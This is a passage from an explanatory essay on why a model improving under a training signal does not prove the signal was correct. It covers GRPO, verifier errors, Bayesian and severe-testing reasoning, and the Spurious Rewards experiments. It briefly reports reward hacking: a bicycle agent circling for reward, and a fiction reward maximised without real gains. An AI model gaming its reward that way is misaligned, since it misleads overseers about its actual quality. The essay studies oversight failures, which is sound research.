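# Why improvement under a training signal does not show that the signal was right

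## Training signals, overseers and the inference from improvement

A large language model is a program that generates text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further on feedback about its own outputs, so that outputs which earn good feedback become more likely. The feedback can come from people, from a program that checks answers, or from another language model. If the model scores higher on tests after this training, researchers often conclude that the feedback was correct. They could also check the feedback directly on many tasks, but on tasks that people cannot judge reliably, the higher scores may be most of the evidence they have, so it matters a good deal whether the conclusion follows.

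### One question, eight answers

The answer to "What is the sum of the multiples of 3 between 1 and 20?" is 63. A language model given this question assigns a probability to every possible response, and each run draws one of them. In this sense the model is a *policy*, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) defines as the probability of producing a response given a prompt. Suppose eight runs yield 63 twice, 60 three times, and 45, 66 and 84 once each.

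The *training signal* consists of the labels, rewards or preferences that determine which of these outputs a training algorithm makes more likely. The *overseer* is whatever issues the signal. Here it can be a few lines of code that compare the final number with 63 and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In other settings it is a person, an AI judge, or a combination of people and programs. A program or model that marks outputs as correct or incorrect is a *verifier*. It produces a *false positive* when it accepts a wrong output and a *false negative* when it rejects a right one, for instance because the response spelled out "sixty-three".

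The *base model* is the model as it stands before the training step under discussion. It may already have gone through a great deal of other training. (Elsewhere the phrase often means a model fresh from its first training on raw text.)

### One training step

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is an algorithm that turns rewards into changes in the policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), still used it to train the specialist models that went into its V4 series. GRPO scores each output against the others for the same prompt. The score has the name *advantage*:

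advantage of output i = (reward of output i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In the example, two of the eight rewards are one and six are zero, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each response that ended in 63 has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each of the other six has (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that every token in the two rewarded responses becomes somewhat more probable in its context, and every token in the other six somewhat less. It limits how far one update can move these probabilities and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. It then moves on to new questions. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 outputs for each question, while many later experiments use eight.

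When all eight outputs earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the question teaches the model nothing. This is common. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a small model on competition mathematics with eight samples per problem, and in 57% of the groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong. (They used a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation.)

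The formula has no term for whether a reward is correct. Suppose a misprint in the answer key changes 63 to 60. The three responses that ended in 60 now have an advantage of about +1.29, the others, including the two correct ones, have about −0.77, and the update runs exactly as before. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that training methods "fully TRUST" the reward signal and warns that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical solutions, are wrong even though well-trained annotators made them with care. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, concludes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

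Researchers commonly measure the result with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A policy that reaches 63 on a quarter of its attempts has an expected pass@1 of 0.25 on this question, but its chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 0.90. If training raises the chance per attempt to three quarters, pass@1 triples while pass@8 rises only from 0.90 to almost 1. A gain in pass@1 without a gain in pass@k therefore suggests that the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. DeepSeekMath reports a similar pattern, in which training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples but did not change pass@k.

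### Signals with and without an answer key

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training on rewards from a verifier, as in the example above. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models. Earlier practice relied on a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two responses they would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a fixed check, such as matching a stored answer or testing whether a response obeys a stated constraint. For programming tasks, the check can be a set of unit tests, small tests that run the program on known cases.

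Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses preferences from a language model instead of from people. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues give a language model a text and two candidate summaries, and use the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "1" and "2" as the preference label. Because the order of the candidates affects the labels, they query the model once in each order and average the results. They train a reward model on these labels and then train the policy against the reward model. In a more direct version, the language model rates each output from 1 to 10 during training, and this rating replaces the reward model's score.

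*Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people or weaker systems supervise models whose work they cannot fully check. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) list several in *Confirmation bias*, including debate, in which two instances of a strong model argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Many of these methods exist to produce training signals. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives two examples. Iterated amplification builds the signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier sub-questions. In weak-to-strong supervision, a less capable model labels the examples that a more capable one learns from.

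AI judges are already part of commercial training. DeepSeek used rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and had the model being trained judge its own outputs on other tasks using written criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar criteria in the published accounts of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3. Scalable oversight protocols are at an earlier stage. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

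RLAIF and scalable oversight are meant for tasks that have no answer key. A good summary or a helpful reply has no single correct form, and the closest thing to a key is the opinion of many human raters, which RLAIF is supposed to avoid the expense of collecting. Scalable oversight faces a further problem, because the human opinion itself may be unreliable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of its examples is deciding what a set of safety experiments implies about a model that nobody can safely test in the situations that matter. Human approval of an answer to such a question does not indicate that the answer is correct. A trustworthy key for these tasks would leave little need for the methods, so researchers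 often try them out on substitute tasks with known answers.

### Right signals and informative signals

Here, a training signal is *right* if it agrees with the intended target on the outputs the model produces, including those nobody checks. It is *informative* if it correlates positively with that target. An informative signal can still be wrong on a whole class of outputs.

Suppose a grader of mathematical proofs judges every proof shorter than a page correctly and accepts every longer one. A policy writes 100 proofs. Of the 80 short ones, 40 are valid, and of the 20 long ones, 5 are valid. The grader accepts the 40 valid short proofs and all 20 long ones, and correctly rejects the other 40. The signal is clearly informative, because 45 of the 60 accepted proofs (75%) are valid, compared with 45% of all the proofs. But it is wrong about 15 of the 20 long proofs, and every mistake is an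 invalid proof it accepted.

Training on this signal can improve the policy's short proofs, since the grader is always correct about them. It also pushes the policy toward longer proofs, because a long proof earns the reward every time and a short one only half the time. A researcher who tests the trained policy on problems with half-page solutions may well see a real gain, but that gain would look the same if the grader had been right about long proofs too.

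### The argument

The inference from improvement to a right signal has three premises:

1. The score rose because the model answers better.
2. It answers better because of the signal's content, that is, because of which outputs the signal marked as right.
3. A signal whose content produced improvement here is right, also where nobody can check.

If all three premises hold, the signal was right, so a critic of the argument has to dispute a premise. Showing that a premise is false removes the argument's support for the conclusion but leaves open whether the signal was right.

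Premise 1 is false if the score rose for some other reason, such as test questions leaking into the training data or the test's grader making the same mistakes as the overseer. Premise 2 is false if a quite different signal would have produced the same gain. For example, researchers raised some models' mathematics scores with random rewards. Premise 3 is false if the signal was accurate enough on some outputs to help but wrong on others, as with the grader of proofs.

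An experiment without weight training gives a simple example of how premise 2 can fail. In *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), a model attempts a task repeatedly, with its earlier attempts and their rewards in the prompt. The researchers compared true, inverted and random rewards with no rewards at all. The model performed better than it did in independent attempts, and the content of the reward made little difference to the improvement, so seeing earlier attempts was apparently enough to produce it.

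Premise 3 looks plausible partly because something close to its converse is plausible. Recchia and colleagues note that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could improve the stronger one. It does not follow that improvement implies accurate judging, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against that inference. The researchers trained small models on medical and scientific questions with AI judges that gave either a true-or-false verdict on each criterion or a rating from 0 to 10. With the stronger of their two judges, ratings led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons, yet that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings where accuracy was measured. Their explanation is that finer scores produce fewer ties within a GRPO group, so more groups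 change the policy. Both the accuracy labels and the final test scores came from other language models, which weakens the result somewhat, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the better policy must have been trained with the more accurate judge.

### Where researchers draw the inference

Published work rarely sets out the argument from improvement in full, but *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate mobile phones, gives a short version. The developers rebuilt the AI judge that rewarded the agent. The new judge checked a list of separate conditions, all of which had to hold, instead of giving one overall verdict, and it judged every attempt five times. The agent's success rate rose from 72.52 to 77.42. The developers had not changed the definition of the reward, and they concluded that the 4.9-point gain came from measuring the same objective more accurately.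 They may well be right, and repeated judging is a sensible way to reduce noise. But the gain alone does not show that the judge became more accurate, because a judge can also become more consistent, or stricter in a way that happens to help, without being right more often.

Other researchers have not inferred from improvement that the training signal was right. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that the reward from an AI judge rose on questions kept out of training as well as on the training questions. The researchers took this as evidence that the gain extended beyond the training questions. They left open whether the judge was reliable, because they had not yet compared it with human graders or other judges.

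Agnihotri and Kapoor make a much more careful case than most. Their overseer was an AI judge that estimated the probability that an answer was correct without seeing the reference answer. After 100 training steps, the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%. They scored this test against reference answers rather than with the judge, which supports premise 1. For premise 2 they added *control runs*, which are identical training runs except that the signal is known to be uninformative or wrong. Their control used a coin flip as the reward and gained 0.65 points, which is within the noise. Training on the answer key itself reached 76.9%. They conclude that the judge's signal caused the improvement, and the evidence for this is good on this model and test, though each condition had only a single run.

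Agnihotri and Kapoor then write that a training signal of this quality is available for problems that have no reference answer. This is premise 3, but they also report results that are a reason not to assume it. When they trained only on the 1,758 problems that the base model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. It recognised 65% of the correct answers and accepted 9 to 10% of the wrong ones. When the judge read computer programs without running them, 74% of those it scored above 0.9 were correct. The policy trained on the hard problems still gained 1.9 points on MATH500, even though the judge missed about a third of the correct answers.

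## How much a rise in performance can show about the signal

A policy can improve when trained on the signal from a judge that makes many mistakes. Simple algebra shows why, and how wrong that signal can be before performance starts to fall.

### What a rise implies

Let R be the reward that the overseer gives an output, and Q the output's true quality. Suppose that training reweights the outputs of the base model in proportion to exp(ηR):

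new probability = old probability × exp(ηR) / Z

Here η measures how hard training has pushed toward higher reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula gives exactly the policy that maximizes average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model, where drift is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A weaker penalty corresponds to a larger η. Real training only approximates this policy.

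The mean quality of the outputs is the sum of Q × old probability × exp(ηR) over all outputs, divided by Z. Both the sum and Z depend on η, and differentiating exp(ηR) brings down a factor of R. The quotient rule then gives

rate of change of mean quality = E[QR] − E[Q] × E[R] = Cov(Q, R)

where E is the average under the current policy. Quality rises as long as outputs with above-average rewards also tend to have above-average quality. If R takes the place of Q, the covariance becomes the variance of R, which is never negative, so the mean reward never falls whatever happens to quality. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, uses the same algebra for a changing mix of tasks and derives the condition under which the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls.

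The gain over a training run is the sum of these rates, so a rise in performance shows that the covariance was positive on average during the run. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives a version for one large step, in which the gain equals the covariance, under the starting policy, between an output's quality and the factor by which training multiplied its probability. The rate formula weights each output by its current probability, so a rise shows that the signal was informative about the outputs the policy was producing, but shows nothing about the rewards on outputs it hardly ever produced.

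The size of the gain is also a poor measure of the signal's accuracy. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so a modest correlation can produce a large gain if the rewards are widely spread. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) finds the same structure in another method, training a policy to imitate its own successful attempts. When success is judged by a proxy, the improvement depends on both how well the proxy correlates with true success and how strongly the choice of action affects the proxy. If that effect is strong enough, training on the proxy can produce more improvement than training on the true criterion.

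### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose a base model gives correct answers with probability 0.30, plainly wrong answers with probability 0.69 and persuasive wrong answers with probability 0.01. Correct answers have quality 1 and all others have quality 0. The overseer gives a reward of 1 to correct answers, 0 to plainly wrong ones and 2 to persuasive wrong ones. The last column of the table shows the share of correct answers under a right signal, which would give a reward of 0 to both kinds of wrong answer.

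| η | Correct (= mean quality) | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Mean reward | Correct under a right signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.62 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.17 | under 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 0.98 |

Mean quality more than doubles by η = 2 and then falls to 0.17 at η = 5, well below its starting value. The reward function never changed, and it was wrong from the start because it gave its highest reward to a kind of wrong answer. In this example the covariance equals the share of correct answers × (1 − mean reward), so quality rises until the mean reward reaches 1, the reward for a correct answer. This happens at η ≈ 2.1, when persuasive wrong answers become as common as plainly wrong ones.

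The problem would be hard to detect early. At the start, reward and quality have a correlation of 0.91 and a covariance of 0.204, and the persuasive wrong answers reduce the covariance by only 0.005. A group of eight samples from the base model has a 92% chance of containing no persuasive wrong answers, and a hand check of 100 samples would find none more than a third of the time. At η = 1, the wrong signal has produced almost as much improvement as the right one would have.

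A high correlation between proxy reward and true reward under the base policy can guarantee some gain in true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) derives a lower bound on that gain from the gain in proxy reward, the correlation, and the distance the policy has moved. The bound weakens as the distance grows. In the example, it guarantees a gain of about 0.31 at η = 2, where the actual gain is 0.34, but at η = 5 it no longer guarantees any gain.

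Real training differs from the reweighting formula, mostly in ways that would make such a flaw harder to notice. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy trained by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO. There, an output's effect on the update scales with its probability, so rare outputs matter even less than in the formula above. If two reward functions differ only on sufficiently improbable outputs, the policies trained on them stay close for any fixed length of training. The longer the training, the rarer those outputs have to be, so the policies do not stay close forever.

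They also prove that training can stall for an arbitrarily long time near an output with a middling reward if the policy rarely produces the highest-reward output at the start. They treat this mainly as an obstacle, because in most of their cases the highest-reward output is also the best one. But in the three-answer example, the correct answers have the middling reward. If persuasive wrong answers were rare enough at the start, a policy could stay highly accurate for a very long time, even though training on the same signal would eventually destroy that accuracy.

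Shang and colleagues' model also allows updates to spill over, so that rewarding one output raises the probability of similar ones. With spillover, the sign of the covariance no longer determines on its own whether quality rises or falls. Quality could rise because the rewarded outputs resemble good ones, so a rise does not even prove that the covariance was positive.

### Many rewards lead to the same best policy

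We can learn more about the signal from a policy trained to perfection than from a partial improvement, but we still can't tell which signal produced the policy.

Two overseers might reward answers to the same question differently. One gives 1 to the answer 63 and 0 to everything else. The other gives 1 to 63, 0.9 to 60 and −5 to 45. The best policy under either overseer always answers 63, so its behaviour doesn't show which one trained it. Yet the first overseer treats 60 and 45 as equally bad, while the second strongly prefers 60.

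Tasks with several steps allow less obvious changes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *reward shaping*, which adds extra rewards along the way to guide learning. They assign each state s of the task an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step, where γ is the rate at which later rewards lose value. Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a two-step task, and ignore discounting. If the potential is 5 at the halfway point and 0 at the start and finish, the agent earns an extra 5 for reaching the halfway point and loses 5 when it moves on. The step that completes the task now has a reward of −4, which looks absurd on its own. But the extra rewards cancel over the whole task, and the best policy is the same as before.

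Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, this is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the task. In lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent was rewarded for progress towards the goal, with no matching penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

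In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much different kinds of data reveal about a reward function, assuming unlimited data. An optimal policy narrows the possible reward functions only to those that make the same actions best in every state. If the data include only the paths the policy takes, they put almost no constraint on the reward in states the policy never visits. A policy that sometimes chooses worse actions, at rates that depend on how good they are, reveals considerably more. But a benchmark score reduces the policy to one number and loses most of that information.

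Two reward functions can be equivalent in the training environment and differ in any way wherever a new environment behaves differently. This has been proved for rewards that depend on what happens after an action as well as on the action itself. Good behaviour in training therefore does not show that the same signal would produce good behaviour elsewhere.

### How far improvement should change one's mind

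None of this means that improvement is worthless as evidence. Bayes' theorem describes how much it is worth:

odds that the signal is right, after seeing improvement = prior odds × P(improvement | right) / P(improvement | wrong)

The *likelihood ratio* is how often right signals improve the model divided by how often wrong signals do. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher starts with even odds that a signal is right, and that right signals improve the model 95% of the time. If wrong signals also improve it 80% of the time, the ratio is about 1.2, and seeing an improvement raises the probability that the signal is right from 50% to only 54%. If wrong signals improve it 10% of the time, the ratio is 9.5 and the probability rises to 90%. The researcher sees the same improvement in both cases, so without some idea of how often wrong signals improve the model, they can't tell how strongly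 it supports the signal being right.

Wrong signals often seem to improve performance. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds that a verifier with random errors still improves accuracy as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlations between the improvement a reward model produced and several measures of how accurately it ranks outputs were all below 0.4, and some were negative. These results depend on how well another reward model stood in for the true reward, but they suggest that the amount of improvement is a poor guide to accuracy among reward models in ordinary use.

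"Wrong" also covers many different signals, and P(improvement | wrong) is an average over them. Suppose, again only for illustration, that half of the probability of a wrong signal belongs to random signals, which improve the model 10% of the time. The other half belongs to partly right signals, which are right on everything the test covers and wrong elsewhere, and which improve the model 95% of the time, as right signals do. P(improvement | wrong) is then 0.525, and improvement raises the probability of a right signal from 50% to 64%. The probability of a random signal falls from 25% to about 3%, but that of a partly right signal rises from 25% to 32%. A partly right signal is still half as probable as a right one, and more improvement on the same kind of test would not change that ratio, because improvement is equally likely under both.

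A control run with a coin-flip reward, such as Agnihotri and Kapoor's, helps to estimate how often a random signal would produce the gain, but it does not show how the judge would do on problems unlike those in the test.

Selective reporting can also weaken the evidence. If a wrong signal has a 10% chance of producing a gain in each of ten independent runs, it has a 65% chance of producing at least one. A right signal would almost certainly produce one too. If a researcher reports only that some configuration improved the model, the probability that the signal is right rises from an initial 50% to about 61%. A gain in a single planned run would have raised it to 90%.

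### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed a related standard that does not rely on prior probabilities. It holds that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe test*, meaning that the data agree with the claim and the test would very probably have produced a less favourable result if the claim were false. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) gives the example of a student who scores very high on a challenging exam. The score is good evidence that the student has mastered the material, because a student who had not would hardly ever score so well. The same score would not be good evidence of mastery if nearly everyone passed the exam.

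Checking for improvement is a way to test the claim that the training signal was right. If wrong signals produce improvement 80% of the time, the test has only a 20% chance of exposing one, so passing it means little. If they produce improvement 10% of the time, the test has a 90% chance of exposing one, so passing it means more.

The Bayesian and severe-testing approaches can still disagree about which rival hypotheses matter. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) consider the claim that 90% of swans are white. If the only alternative is that all swans are black, one white swan is decisive. If the alternative is that fewer than 80% are white, one white swan barely helps to decide between them. They conclude that a test is severe only relative to particular alternatives, and they criticize Mayo for leaving this out of the formal account. Mayo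 (2025), in *Severe Testing*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same example. The white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it does little to rule out the other ways "90% are white" could be false. Mayo calls it a fallacy to treat data as good evidence for a hypothesis merely because one selected rival does much worse.

Both points seem right for training signals. A coin-flip reward is an extreme rival, like the hypothesis that all swans are black, and ruling it out leaves many others. But nobody can test for every way a signal could be wrong, particularly on outputs that nobody can check, so van Dongen and colleagues are right to ask for specific alternatives. Mayo's own wording allows a test to look for a specific flaw. A researcher can reasonably claim that an experiment would have exposed a random signal, or one that rewards only length, but should claim no more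 than that.

van Dongen and colleagues also stress that risky predictions make better tests. They borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which one theory predicts rain in Turin on three days of the next month and another names the three days. "The model will improve" is closer to the first kind of prediction, because many signals would make it come true. A prediction that the gain will match training on the answer key, and will appear on a named class of problems that the overseer has never graded, is riskier and would count for more if it succeeded.

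### When improvement is all that matters

Many developers would object that they wanted a better model and got one, and that they never wanted to know whether the signal was right. Skalse and colleagues similarly regard ambiguity in rewards as harmless when every reward compatible with the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. Mayo and Spanos describe a comparable position in statistics, which holds that a test is justified only because people who follow it will rarely go wrong in the long run.

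A flawed training signal has served its purpose if people can check the results and find them good. For example, a company might train a model to write database queries, test it on fresh queries with known results, and then use it for the same kind of work. Developers may even prefer an inaccurate signal, because it sometimes works better than an accurate one. Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow pairs of instructions, giving it either half a point for each instruction it followed or one point only if it followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit sometimes taught the model only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. They also prove that deliberately underrating mediocre outputs can speed up training.

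The objection also depends on stopping at the right time. In the three-answer example, the model is much better at η = 2, but the reward keeps rising to η = 5, so a developer has a reason to stop at η = 2 only if they measure quality directly. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from training a model to write fiction. The training was meant to exploit the idea that judging a story is easier than writing one. With a fixed set of criteria, the training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against the base model did not consistently improve. The researchers could see this only because a separate model, GPT-5.2, judged the win rate.

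The objection that improvement is enough fails when people want to rely on the judge for something they cannot check, which is what scalable oversight is meant for. They may want to use the same judge on harder problems, train against it for longer, or let it decide whether another model's work is acceptable. Each of these uses depends on how the judge treats outputs that had little or no effect on the improvement, and the improvement gives the least evidence about those outputs. It is a good reason to use the model on similar tasks, but not a reason to trust the judge on different ones.

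### When performance does not improve

A lack of improvement does not show that the signal was wrong either, because a right signal can fail to improve a model.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, while one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly can produce it quickly. Accuracy here depends only on how a reward model orders outputs, but the speed of training depends on how far apart it scores the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. If those scores are nearly equal, the policy hardly changes, even when their order is perfect. The inaccurate model succeeds because it gives one good output a much higher reward than everything else, and its mistakes about the rest do little harm.

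They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, again using a reward model as the true reward. They compressed the differences in reward between outputs without changing the ranking. Training with this compressed reward was significantly slower than training with less accurate reward models, which correctly ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training data), one of the inaccurate reward models even produced more improvement than the true reward, but this advantage did not last. With longer training, the gains from inaccurate rewards levelled off sooner and could turn into losses, so accuracy mattered more.

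Training can also fail because of the base model. Rad and colleagues point out that if a model never produces a correct answer to a problem, there is nothing to reinforce, even with a perfect verifier. Some checkpoints (saved versions of a model) likewise fail to improve under correct rewards. With the first set of illustrative numbers above, a failure to improve would lower the probability that the signal is right from 50% to 20%, but only because those numbers assume that a right signal nearly always works. If no signal would improve the model, failure is equally likely whether the signal is right or wrong, so it doesn't change that probability.

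## Random and incorrect rewards that raise mathematics scores

The argument's second premise is that a model's improvement depends on which outputs the signal marked as right. Researchers can test this by rewarding outputs at random, or rewarding wrong ones, and checking whether the model still improves. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Spurious Rewards* and found large improvements in one popular family of models. A *spurious reward* is one that is uncorrelated or negatively correlated with correctness.

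### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, on questions from DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics problems. Many researchers who study reinforcement learning for reasoning use this model in their experiments. For each question, the model generated 16 responses, and each response received a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows how much each of five reward rules raised accuracy on MATH500 from its starting value of 49.4%.

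| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain in points | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | its answer matches the answer key | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| Incorrect labels | its answer matches a label chosen because it is wrong | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 | 70.8% |
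| Format only | it puts some answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain that rewarding them by the answer key did. With 500 test questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 2.2 points, so luck in the choice of questions cannot explain the coin flip's gain of 21.4 points. It could explain the 2-point difference between the answer key and the majority vote.

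To build the incorrect labels, Shao and colleagues took the base model's most common answer to each training question and kept only the questions where that answer was wrong, so a correct response always earned 0. Some labels built this way can be right by accident. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which 16.4% of labels built from a model's wrong answers proved correct. The run is not a strict control, because it also used a different and presumably harder selection of questions.

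*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) suggests two reasons why the incorrect labels helped. Many wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reward may reinforce reasoning that is mostly sound. A response can also match the label only if it states a final answer that the checker can extract, so the reward favours complete responses. The test questions are different from the training questions, so the model carries over a way of answering rather than the particular wrong answers.

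Random rewards also raised accuracy when the probability of reward was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 instead of 0.5. The gains eventually reached 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.001, more than 98% of the groups contain no rewarded response and so have no effect, which leaves about one group with any effect in each batch of 64 questions. At a probability of 0, all responses in a group get the same reward, and the model did not change.

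### Newer questions and other models

The spurious rewards raised scores much less on newer questions. Shao and colleagues tested the model on 30 questions from each of two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school contest. On the 2024 questions, training with the answer key added 15.3 points, the format reward 10.3, and the incorrect and random rewards 10.2 each. The 2025 questions appeared after every model in the study had been released. On those, the answer key clearly outperformed the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Differences of less than about two points mean little on such a small test.

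Other models responded differently. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, improved clearly with all four non-random rewards. Two versions of OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, made significant gains only with the answer key and stayed roughly flat with spurious rewards. Meta's Llama models gained little from spurious rewards and sometimes got worse.

This matters for methods that researchers have tested mainly on Qwen. Shao and colleagues tried two such methods on ten models: test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority vote on unlabelled test questions, and one-shot reinforcement learning, which uses a single labelled example. On Qwen models, both raised scores as much as rewards based on the answer key did, but they often produced no gain on the other models. A researcher who had tried only Qwen would probably have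 concluded that the signals were good.

The probability of improvement under a wrong signal, P(improvement | wrong) in Bayes' theorem, depends on the model and the test as well as on the signal. It seems to be high for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, so a gain there is weak evidence for any new reward. It seems to be much lower for OLMo 2, where the same gain would be stronger evidence. Researchers can't safely take this probability from another experiment. Agnihotri and Kapoor's coin-flip reward had almost no effect on the same test, but their model started from a much higher score. In its plain-language summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including spurious rewards as controls.

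### Code reasoning

Shao and colleagues then looked for something that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did and that training made more common. Before training, 65% of its MATH500 responses contained Python code, although it could not run code. The model wrote a program and then predicted its output, which Shao and colleagues call *code reasoning*. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), for example, it wrote a few lines of Python, predicted the output 10.816653826391969, and correctly concluded that the answer was 3√13.

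Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for responses without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) During training, the share of responses with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps for most of the rewards. With random rewards it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. When rewards were based on the answer key, the share rose and then fell as the model became more accurate in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the answer key taught the model something that the other rewards did not.

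They also divided the test questions by how the model answered them before and after training. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the net gain came from questions where the model switched from ordinary language to code, and 21.4% came from questions it answered in ordinary language both times.

A rough calculation also suggests that the switch to code caused only part of the gain. If responses in code and responses in words had each kept their original accuracy, a code share of 95.6% would have given an overall accuracy of about 59.5%, but the run with random rewards reached 70.8%. The calculation assumes that the questions the model first answered in words were no easier or harder than the rest.

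Experiments that directly changed the use of code give better evidence of cause and effect. Forcing every response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, and that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for any response that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps it used code in more than 99% of its responses, and its accuracy rose at least as much as it had with the prompt.

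Forbidding code gave a more mixed result. When responses could earn a reward only if they did not contain "python", the format reward stopped helping. Incorrect labels still raised MATH500 accuracy as much as before, although their gains on harder tests shrank. Rewards based on the answer key also still helped. Code reasoning therefore probably explains much of the improvement from the format reward and less of the improvement from incorrect labels.

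Other habits seem to matter too. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, and a reward for responses in which no string occurred more than ten times also improved their scores. The base model was so sensitive to its prompt that a passage of meaningless placeholder Latin raised its accuracy to 68.8%. Some of the gain from training may therefore reflect a starting score that was lower than the model's actual ability.

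Other models improved by writing less code. Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its responses but was more accurate without it (61.5% against 39.9%). It used less code after training on the answer key, the majority vote or even the incorrect labels. On average, 93.9% of its gain came from questions where it switched from code to ordinary language. A version of OLMo 2 with the same weakness got worse with the format reward or the incorrect labels alone. When Shao and colleagues added the ban on "python", the model gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively. The effect of a spurious reward therefore depends heavily on what the model already does and how well that works.

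### How clipping could give noise a direction

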